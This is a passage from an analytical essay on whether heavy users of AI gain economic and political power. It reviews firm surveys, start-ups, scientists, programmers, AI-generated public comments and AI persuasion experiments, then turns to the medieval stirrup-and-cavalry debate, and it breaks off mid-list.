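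The largest of these surveys covers many more small businesses. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers that about 117,000 American businesses gave the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026. They found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, and that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. The 18 per cent is far below the 69 per cent in Yotzov's survey, probably in part because the Census Bureau asked about the previous two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues asked firms to tick any of several technologies, including robotics and image processing. Only about one in ten of the businesses the Census Bureau surveyed responded, so those that did may not be typical.

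*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially. That fits the strong claim better than the S&P 500 results do, but the growth may have come first, since a growing firm has more money and more reasons to try AI in another department. Only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common among firms that had built AI into many functions or invested in it heavily. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those differences, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no clear link with job losses. Savings on wages may therefore come from reorganising a firm around AI rather than from employees' individual use of it.

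### Do the gains go to large firms or small ones?

In the 2010s, a company that wanted AI usually had to build it. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina and colleagues measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, and brought out more new products. Marciniak notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that the gains went mainly to larger firms, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

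This is the clearest case of AI helping leading firms pull further ahead, but it may be a poor guide to the present. Those firms needed specialists and large datasets of their own, which small competitors could rarely afford. A ten-person firm can now rent a better model than any of them had. Large firms still have other advantages, such as customer data and more sales over which to spread the cost of reorganising. Yu and colleagues found that deep adopters outside technology had about 20 per cent more employees than when they reported no use of AI. They suspect that being larger leads firms to adopt AI more than the reverse.

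Evidence from start-ups suggests that a firm can also use AI to stay small. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied companies built around AI. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, they examined nearly 2,900 start-ups from the American accelerator Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies. In the Y Combinator group, AI-native firms had 25 per cent fewer employees and flatter hierarchies than other start-ups of the same age and industry. Their share of engineers was 13 per cent higher, while their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower.

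Investors valued the AI-native firms about as highly as the others. A firm with three quarters of the staff and the same valuation is worth a third more per employee (1/0.75 = 1.33). In the broader group, AI-native firms had only 12 per cent fewer staff, so the same valuation would make them worth 14 per cent more per employee.

But a valuation is a forecast, and investors may overvalue anything connected with AI. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by more than 600 per cent after it announced it would become "NewBird AI". Revenue per employee would be a better test of whether small AI-native teams already produce more. Selection is also a problem, because founders with stronger technical skills may be more likely to start AI companies and to manage with fewer staff. The ten-week experiment with start-ups avoided this problem by randomly choosing which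 firms studied the AI cases.

AI-native firms also differ from firms whose staff merely use AI heavily. Kim and Koning think AI-native firms stay small mainly because they build AI into what they sell. A company that sells an AI tutor, for example, doesn't need to hire tutors, even if its accountant never uses a chatbot. Such a company often depends on a larger one for its model. Marciniak warns that the same technology companies can be suppliers, investors and competitors to the firms that build on their systems. The start-up may take customers from an older tutoring chain and later lose them to its model supplier.

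Cheaper growth could also produce more challengers. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) describes research in which venture capitalists backed more companies but invested less in each, and growth became less tied to payroll size. If entering a market takes five people instead of fifty, a successful firm has more potential rivals. A heavy user could then displace an established company more easily, but would also have more trouble keeping its lead.

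### Scientists who use AI

Career records can cover much more of a person's working life than a trial can. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

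These are among the largest differences between users and non-users in any field. Promotion matters particularly for the strong claim because project leaders can hire people and choose what they work on. Someone who becomes a project leader early can turn an advantage at work into a small amount of power over others, then use that power to get further ahead.

The selection effects could be just as large. A chemist who joins a well-funded laboratory with a lot of data is more likely both to use machine learning and to publish often. Part of the difference could also come from counting anyone with at least one AI-assisted paper as a user, because people who write more papers have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 5 per cent chance of using AI, someone with 5 papers would have a 23 per cent chance of having used it at least once, and someone with 30 papers would have a 79 per cent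 chance (1 − 0.95^30). Users would then have published more on average than non-users, even if AI made nobody more productive.

The earlier promotions are harder to explain in this way, but people who learned machine learning also moved into a field that was growing fast and needed leaders. Much of the data comes from before chatbots, when using AI in research usually meant building a model to analyse data. Few scientists had the skills to do that, so the advantage of those who did may not carry over to someone who asks an agent to do the analysis.

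Citations also resemble a contest, since a paper can discuss only so much earlier work and readers have limited time. If every chemist published three times as many papers, the average paper would probably attract fewer readers. Hao and colleagues found signs that science as a whole gains less from AI than individual scientists do. AI-assisted research covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less.

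### Programmers and the value of experience

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti and colleagues examined more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They trained a model to recognise Python functions written by AI, and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States by about the end of 2024. This use of AI raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6 per cent.

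The least experienced developers used AI most, for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced ones. But only the experienced developers became more productive, so heavier use alone was not enough to raise productivity. Experienced developers were also quicker to move into new areas of programming. Similarly, inside companies, junior workers send more messages but senior workers save more time.

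This finding conflicts with the trials in which less experienced developers gained more from a coding assistant. One possible reason is that employers usually give their developers defined tasks, while people on GitHub often decide for themselves what to build. An experienced developer may also be quicker to notice that the AI's code solves the wrong problem.

Daniotti and colleagues reduced the selection problem by following the same developers over time. But starting an ambitious project may lead a developer both to use more AI and to write more code. Contributions are also a rough measure of output, because one line that fixes a serious fault may be worth more than a thousand other lines. The data predate agents taking over long programming tasks, so the 3.6 per cent gain is probably out of date.

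### Skill doesn't always protect a career

Higher output doesn't necessarily lead to a better career. Marciniak discusses research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) on freelancers whose work AI could produce, such as writers and illustrators. Their employment and earnings fell after ChatGPT and AI image generators came out, and a strong record didn't protect them. Some of the best freelancers may have lost more than average. The study doesn't show how much AI each freelancer used, but its findings suggest that heavy users could lose work if their clients start using AI themselves.

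Yotzov and colleagues cite an analysis of American payroll records in which generative AI reduced employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent, relative to other workers. Junior employees also send the most messages to AI at work, so the heaviest users by that measure are in the age group whose jobs seem most at risk. Using AI may still help junior employees compete with one another, even as the number of junior jobs falls.

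*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the American evidence with evidence from Denmark, where the economic effects were smaller than 1 per cent. The Danish evidence is early, and Danish employers may have adopted AI differently, but it suggests that labour markets may not all reward or punish users in the same way.

### What the late-2026 totals can show

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Any gains by heavy users have not yet produced an obvious jump in economy-wide productivity.

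The national productivity figure can't show whether gains are spread across all firms or concentrated in a few. If every firm became 2.1 per cent more productive, total output would rise by 2.1 per cent. It would rise by the same amount if firms that produce a tenth of all output became 21 per cent more productive and the rest did not improve. Only the second case would support the strong claim.

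*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the *International Business Times*, reported that employees' pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We would expect a fall like this if the gains from AI were going to owners of capital. But AI can't explain the whole decline, because labour's share has been falling in advanced economies since the 1980s, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out.

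Labour's share also doesn't separate users of AI from its owners. Someone who runs a one-person software company with a hundred agents is a heavy user, but her profits don't count as employees' pay. The salary of an OpenAI engineer who helps build the models does count. If an insurance company uses AI to replace half its clerks and keeps the savings, labour's share falls because a user has gained. If the AI supplier then raises its prices and takes those savings, the money moves from a user to an owner, but labour's share stays as low as before.

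Figures on industry concentration have the same weakness. They measure whether a few firms account for a growing share of sales, but not whether those firms are gaining because they use AI well, because they sell it, or for some other reason. Sales were already becoming more concentrated in many industries during the computer era, and some firms, such as Amazon, both use AI and sell it. Yu and colleagues found that the surge in AI-related investment was confined to a handful of technology companies. Amazon, Google and Meta planned to invest roughly $500 billion between them in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. If sales become more concentrated in such companies, the cause may be that everyone else is using the AI they sell.

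Payments between firms would be more informative than revenue per employee, because they would show how much of its extra revenue a firm that uses AI pays to its AI supplier. Revenue per employee stays the same whatever the firm pays for AI.

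## Elections, lobbying and government: whether heavy use buys political influence

A heavy user of AI who gets richer gains political power only if her money or work changes what a government does. She could use AI to do more political work (such as lobbying and suing), to persuade people more effectively, or to earn money that she then donates. AI seems most useful for influencing decisions that few people follow closely. The largest donations come from the owners of AI companies, not from users.

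### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The board's staff expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

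Campaigners and legislators often cite this case as proof that AI can swing a government decision, but CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in the campaign, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Some of the emails were odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several came from a single address under different names. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied, three of whom knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five were typical, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

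It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had an influence. But the margin was two votes, and any of three other pressures could also have been enough. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and many people at the meeting were worried about the cost of new equipment.

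CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database to produce the 20,000 messages, a response rate of about 4 per cent. If that is true, finding people willing to lend their names was harder than writing the messages. A heavy user of AI who had neither such a database nor a client to pay for access to one couldn't have run the same campaign honestly.

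Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also said they had never sent the comments that air regulators received in their names through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI tools. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages.

### Why more comments don't necessarily bring more influence

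People could flood public consultations with comments long before they had chatbots. In 2017 broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments to the US Federal Communications Commission against regulation of their industry, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. Until September 2026 it was even easier to inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments on proposed rules. The form asked how many people a submission represented and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

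Large numbers of public comments attract press coverage, but US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. As Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the substance of the arguments matters more under the law. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments as federal employees, say that a few useful submissions can get lost among thousands of others.

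Fan and Yao (2026) tested whether comments affect specific parts of a rule in *Who Gets Heeded?*. They divided proposals by the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2010 and 2022 into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked which ones the agency changed. It revised 69 per cent of those that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. But when they compared obligations within the same proposal, the difference could have been due to chance, and most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. The agency revised obligations that a commenter had opposed about as often as those that a commenter had supported.

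Fan and Yao think the inequality arises before the agency responds. Anyone may comment on a 200-page proposal, but not everyone can find the clause that affects them, understand it and explain what is wrong with it. AI can help with all three, which could narrow the gap or widen it. A tenants' group might do in an afternoon what once required a lawyer, while a trade association that already has lawyers might use AI to examine every proposal from every agency.

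Wording from a well-written public comment can become law. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and used AI models to match the points in them to particular provisions. Of the comments matched to provisions that agencies modified, 11 per cent contained wording that went directly into the final rule, compared with 26 per cent for newly added provisions. The agencies may have planned some of these changes anyway, but a lobbyist who supplies usable text at least saves them the work of writing it.

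Chatbots don't yet produce such text without help. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models how to change proposed rules, only 18 to 30 per cent of the feedback matched points that people had made. It was more general than the human comments, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Feedback from most of the models agreed most with comments from government and least with those from labour unions, and telling the models to adopt a persona didn't solve the problem. A union might therefore weaken its case by letting a chatbot choose its arguments, but could gain if it supplied evidence from its members and used AI to draft the comment. The stronger Kenyan business owners may have gained in a similar way, because they knew which advice to follow.

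### How officials have responded

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public participation depends on some effort. An official who receives a long letter can infer that its writer cares about the issue. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he asked, how does the official know "what really matters to the public anymore"? Officials who can't tell will probably give letters less weight, so a heavy user who sends many more letters may gain less from each one.

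Cabaldon responded with a bill, SB 1159, which passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It became law on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems don't count as persons under the state's main laws on public meetings, records and rulemaking. People may use AI for their own submissions if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted the government.

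According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct public participation and do little about fraud. Legislators then added an explicit right to use AI for one's own submissions. But the law seems to leave room for well-funded campaigns. If a firm finds 20,000 real people and each approves one letter written by AI, nobody has impersonated anyone or submitted more than an ordinary volume of letters.

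Other officials are trying to check who sends comments. The Los Angeles regulator is considering human verification for every submission, and some agencies might screen for AI-generated comments, according to Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In March 2026, 22 Californian officials asked prosecutors to investigate the two air-quality campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). But Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Planning Magazine that extra checks would discourage real people from taking part. Professional lobbyists will complete a verification form more readily than first-time commenters.

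### Can AI persuade voters?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. In three studies, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statements again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

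When researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved by 8.3 points more than in a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the change. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

More computation made the models only slightly more persuasive. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computation moved opinions by another 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers also used more computation during conversations by having a model write at least 12 possible replies each time and a second model pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added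 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones, and it made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign with much less money could therefore nearly match a richer rival's AI. Giving the models personal information about participants added just 0.4 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between AI and human persuaders. People discussed British policy in writing with either an AI model or a human who could win cash prizes for changing their minds. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

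| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. This practice narrowed the AI's lead slightly, though the debaters' improvement could be due to chance. The AI seems to win by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test with real donations, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

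Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that political contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. Their results show that a campaign using AI has a big advantage over one that relies on people typing. If both campaigns use AI, the relevant gap is between their models, and the 2025 experiments suggest that this gap is much smaller and depends only partly on computation.

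Campaigns also have to get voters to talk to their chatbots. The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, while most voters can ignore a message from a campaign. Suppose 1 per cent of voters have a conversation, one in ten of them switches sides, and 40 per cent of the switchers keep their new opinion until election day. Only 0.04 per cent of all voters would vote differently, which would change the margin between two candidates by 0.08 percentage points. That could decide an extremely close election, but not most elections.

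Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics, so even a slight political slant in the answers could reach far more voters than any campaign's own chatbot. The company that trains and runs the model holds this power, and others don't gain it by using the model heavily.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The most visible AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections also came from owners. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures cover only early commitments.

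Few people could make comparable donations just by using AI well. Suppose a consultant uses it to raise her income from $100,000 to $170,000 and gives a tenth of the increase to a political campaign. It would take more than 14,000 people like her to donate $100 million in a year. A heavy user who builds a very valuable company could give that much alone, but she would then be a large owner of capital herself.

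When a donor's candidates win, the money may not be the reason, because donors often support people who would have won anyway. The two groups also wanted different laws, so some of their spending probably cancelled out. The owners of AI companies would need to agree on what they want before they could use their combined wealth as a single political force.

They may agree about taxes and competition law, which affect all of them. Krugman says American wealth is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He considers this concentration both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. The strong claim depends on this feedback between money and politics, but the feedback began long before chatbots and would help heavy users of AI only if they were also rich.

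### When both sides use AI

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders describe AI in politics as an arms race in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Citizens and lobbyists use AI to write more comments, so officials use AI to read and answer them. By one 2025 estimate, people wrote a fifth of submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with AI assistance. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage in this race to be temporary, while the companies that supply the AI profit whoever is ahead.

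In the contest formula, too, competitors who increase their effort equally gain nothing on each other, but they gain on anyone who does not increase theirs. Suppose a developer, an environmental group and a residents' association each send an agency ten equally good submissions, so each supplies a third of the total. If the first two start using AI and send 100 each, while the residents still send ten, the residents' share falls to about 5 per cent and the other two shares rise to about 48 per cent each.

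A temporary lead can also have lasting results if a decision is hard to reverse. California changed its law about 15 months after the vote on gas heaters, but the change didn't revive the rejected rules. The board had sent them to a committee, and in spring 2026 it still had no timetable for reconsidering them. A lobby that uses a new tool a year before its opponents might win a tax exemption, a pipeline permit or a favourable court ruling and keep it for decades. The strong claim could therefore hold in politics even if heavy users lose their lead in using AI, provided they win enough lasting decisions while they are ahead, especially if some of those decisions make later ones easier to win.

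### Where votes limit the power of AI

A person has one vote, however many AI agents she runs. AI companies and their allies faced this limit on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict building data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

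These votes are strong evidence against the idea that owning or using powerful AI is enough to win any political contest. They don't show that voters will usually prevail, because a data centre is unusually easy to oppose. People can see it, they expect to pay for it through their bills, and the question on the ballot is simple. The measures probably also reached the ballot mainly where opposition was already strong. A rejected developer can try another town, and a local vote can't change national AI policy.

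Most government decisions are never put directly to voters. An agency decides how to define a pollutant, a court interprets a contract, and a legislative aide chooses the wording of an amendment. Few people have time to follow this work, so someone who uses AI to read every draft and respond overnight may gain an advantage without having to persuade the public. Money and expertise also already have the most influence on decisions like these. Fan and Yao cite an earlier study in which comments from businesses, but not from other groups, affected the content of final rules.

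In planning disputes, AI may help ordinary residents as much as professional lobbyists. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. Hannah and Paul George created it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a project near their home in Kent. A planning objection can succeed on a single good legal point, so one resident with the right argument may achieve more than a petition signed by a thousand neighbours. But if the service helps every resident object to every project, it could make housing harder to build without giving any one resident more power.

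Courts offer heavy users similar advantages and limits. A litigant doesn't need majority support, and an AI model can search thousands of earlier rulings for a useful argument. Former federal officials warn that judges may overturn government actions because agencies used AI to produce them, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An opponent with enough AI could check a whole rule for such weaknesses. But judges still take time to hear cases, and Schneier and Sanders note that after Brazil's courts adopted AI to sort cases, they received more cases filed with AI's help. California also bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, under a law described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

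### Could citizens lose their leverage?

One person, one vote limits the power of AI only while rulers respect votes. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, argues that advanced AI could remove some of the reasons they do. It treats the spread of voting rights largely as a bargain, in which elites gave ordinary people political rights partly to get large armies, educated workers and taxes to pay for wars. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars.

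AI could weaken the citizens' side of this bargain by doing their jobs and, through automated weapons, some of their fighting. Strikes would cost employers less, and governments would need fewer soldiers willing to risk their lives. If AI also concentrated wealth, the rich would have more to lose if voters chose to redistribute it. They might spend more to prevent that, which would concentrate wealth further. Von Knebel thinks elites might still provide basic services to keep the public content, as the Gulf monarchies do, without needing to give people any say.

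*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, puts more emphasis on surveillance. In the past, governments needed many informants, police officers and analysts to monitor their people, and any of them could refuse. With AI, a government could search camera footage, messages and financial records using far fewer people. The essay suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. A ruler who needs 10,000 officers is easier to restrain than one who needs 100.

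The historical explanation is uncertain because, as Von Knebel acknowledges, modern democracy is too recent and the cases too few to separate its causes reliably. He finds little support for the theory that rulers shared power because they feared armed citizens, since countries with many guns aren't noticeably more democratic. Studies also disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, one of the advantages he thinks AI might take from them.

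A right may also survive for a different reason than the one it was granted for. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and receive generous public pensions. Elites who no longer needed workers would still have to take power away from people who already had votes, courts and political parties. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults still work, and their children would object if the government took away their vote. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners might lose that protection.

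The argument also depends on how much work AI replaces. Governments still need people to pay taxes, repair equipment and staff their armies, and employees' pay is still about half of US national income. If the last weak links take decades to automate, as Jones expects, citizens will have time to use their leverage to tax AI companies, spread the ownership of capital or strengthen legal limits on surveillance. They may be slow to act, because it won't be clear at any single election that their leverage is about to disappear. But Krugman thinks the effects of AI might provoke a backlash against concentrated wealth, and the votes on data centres show that many Americans already oppose part of the industry's expansion.

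AI could also give small groups more power to resist. Von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons might spread beyond governments, so rulers could still have reason to fear their citizens. That would be a dangerous way to preserve political equality, since terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons.

If citizens did lose their leverage, most heavy users of AI would lose theirs too, because directing agents is also work that AI could take over. Using AI more than their neighbours would give them no control over the data centres or the police. Power would pass to governments and the owners of AI systems, some of whom might hardly use AI.

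## Cavalry and aristocracy: when a costly technology made a ruling class

Cavalry is the best-known example of a technology that may have created a ruling class. In medieval Europe, the small minority who fought on horseback also held much of the land, judged the people who farmed it and passed their position on to their children. If fighting on horseback gave them that position, all five steps of the strong claim have come true at least once. But they may have already been powerful and taken up the warhorse because they could afford it, in which case the link between cavalry and aristocracy is largely a selection effect.

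### White's stirrup thesis

The historian Lynn White made the most famous case for the first view in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, explains his argument, which has five links:

1. The stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany, and in the 730s their leader Charles Martel saw what it could do.
2. Stirrups braced the rider, so he could hold a lance firmly and strike with the weight of the galloping horse. Historians call this mounted shock combat.
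3. It required horses, armour and training that few people could afford.
4. Charles Martel therefore gave warriors land to support them and their horses.
5. These grants grew into feudalism, in which a lord gave land to a vassal in return for loyalty and military service, and produced an aristocracy of mounted warriors.

According to Sloan's *The Stirrup Controversy* (1994), White was reviving a theory of the German historian Heinrich Brunner, who had argued that Charles Martel created a feudal cavalry to fight Muslim invaders from Spain. White accepted most of this but thought the stirrup, not the invaders, led Martel to create the cavalry.

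The high cost of mounted warfare is the best-supported part of the argument. The blogger Boris Smus, summarising White's book, says one knight's equipment cost about as much as 20 oxen, when a peasant family relied on two. Bachrach (1988) calculated in *Caballus et Caballarius in Medieval Warfare* that a 1,300-pound warhorse ate about 12 pounds of grain a day, or roughly two tonnes a year. Before the Crusades, farmers in much of Europe harvested only about two grains for each one they sowed, so one horse ate the surplus of about nine farm workers. It also needed hay, fresh straw, skilled care and at least two hours' hard training a day.

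### What White's critics found

Peter Sawyer attacked the thesis in 1963, in a review he wrote with Rodney Hilton. He accused White of "technical determinism", explaining a complicated social change by a single invention. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach each published an article that re-examined the original evidence. Hemming thinks they largely demolished the thesis.

One problem is that stirrups seem to have come into use too late. Hemming quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who concludes from surviving pictures that Western riders didn't use stirrups until at least a century after stirrups had supposedly helped to build the Carolingian empire. Even then, riders were slow to change how they fought. The Bayeux Tapestry, made around 1080, shows Norman horsemen with stirrups, but many are still throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. The English at Hastings in 1066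 knew about stirrups but fought on foot.

Riders also didn't need stirrups to use a heavy lance. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle from archaeological finds. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried one on her horse. They showed that the saddle held a rider firmly enough for high-impact combat.

Cavalry may not have been the most important part of the Frankish army either. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* (2010) cites Bachrach's conclusion that it was not the "decisive arm" under Charles Martel and his sons, partly because a mounted charge was useless in a siege or a marsh. Bachrach thinks mounted troops played only a small part in warfare throughout the Middle Ages. Their horses could travel only about 20 miles on a day when they had to be ready to fight.

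Finally, other societies had similar cavalry without feudalism. Sloan notes that the Byzantines and Arabs both used armoured horsemen with stirrups. The Lombards of northern Italy had heavy cavalry too, and after Charlemagne conquered them, they became the main strike force in his wars in Hungary. If stirrups led to feudalism among the Franks, something else about Frankish society must have made the difference.

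Sloan describes an explanation by another German historian, Hans Delbrück, that reverses the causation. Good infantry requires a disciplined society, because large numbers of men have to train together and hold formation under attack. The Franks valued individual heroes, and their leaders kept small bands of strong fighters. It made sense to give these men the best equipment for fighting as individuals, including a horse. Such a band could control a district of untrained farmers even if it couldn't beat a Roman legion.

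On this account, an existing elite adopted cavalry, much as companies that were already large and rich were the most likely to buy ChatGPT. But horses could still have helped that elite pull further ahead. A lord with 20 riders could take land from a neighbour with five, then use it to support more riders. White wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door", and that a society's condition and its leaders' imagination determine whether anyone goes through it. This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the one that made him famous.

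### Who fights and who controls the weapons

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued more generally that inequality tends to fall when rulers need a large share of the population to fight, because they have to keep those people loyal. He called the share of a population that takes part in war the military participation ratio. When a few specialists with expensive equipment can win wars, they can take what they want from everyone else.

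If a kingdom of a million people relies on 5,000 knights, and a city of 100,000 relies on 15,000 citizens with spears, soldiers make up 0.5 per cent of the kingdom and 15 per cent of the city. Andreski would therefore expect the city to be more equal. But he also considered how tightly commanders controlled their soldiers, because large numbers don't help people who can't act together. Prussia, for example, conscripted a large share of its peasants in the eighteenth century but didn't give them much say in anything.

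In *Technology, Tradition, and the State in Africa* (1971), the anthropologist Jack Goody compared who controlled the supply of weapons in two kinds of West African state. On the savannah, nobles owned horses, and power tended to be spread across a ruling group of horsemen. In the forests nearer the coast, tsetse flies carried a disease that killed horses, and states such as Asante and Dahomey came to rely on guns. European traders brought guns and gunpowder by sea, so a king who controlled the trade could control the weapons, and power in these states was more centralised.

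A rider could breed another horse, but a musketeer who ran out of powder depended on the king. Most heavy users of AI are in the musketeer's position. The model they use runs on someone else's computers, and its provider or a government can cut them off, as happened to Fable's customers in June 2026. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own hardware is more like the rider, although she can't make replacement chips herself.

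Carles Boix, a political scientist, connects weapons to economic inequality in *Political Order and Inequality* (2015). He starts with a society of near equals in which new techniques make some people more productive, which tempts the others to rob them. The producers can defend themselves together, or they can submit to specialists in violence who protect and tax them. Weapons that favour a few specialists, such as warhorses, make submission more likely, and the specialists then grow rich at everyone else's expense.

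This is a problem for the strong claim, because in Boix's theory high productivity makes people worth robbing but doesn't give them power. A consultant who earns ten times as much as her neighbours by running agents all night would be an attractive target for taxation. She could join a ruling class only if she or her allies also controlled some armed force.

Rulers partly choose what kind of army they have, which weakens all three theories. A king who is afraid of his peasants may prefer 500 loyal knights to a militia of 20,000, even if the militia would fight better. His reliance on cavalry would then be a result of inequality rather than its cause.

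### Did cavalry make societies more complex?

The largest statistical test of cavalry's effects is by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a database of world history, which gave them information on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured social complexity in three ways:

- **Scale:** the society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement.
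- **Hierarchy:** the average number of levels in its administration, army and settlements.
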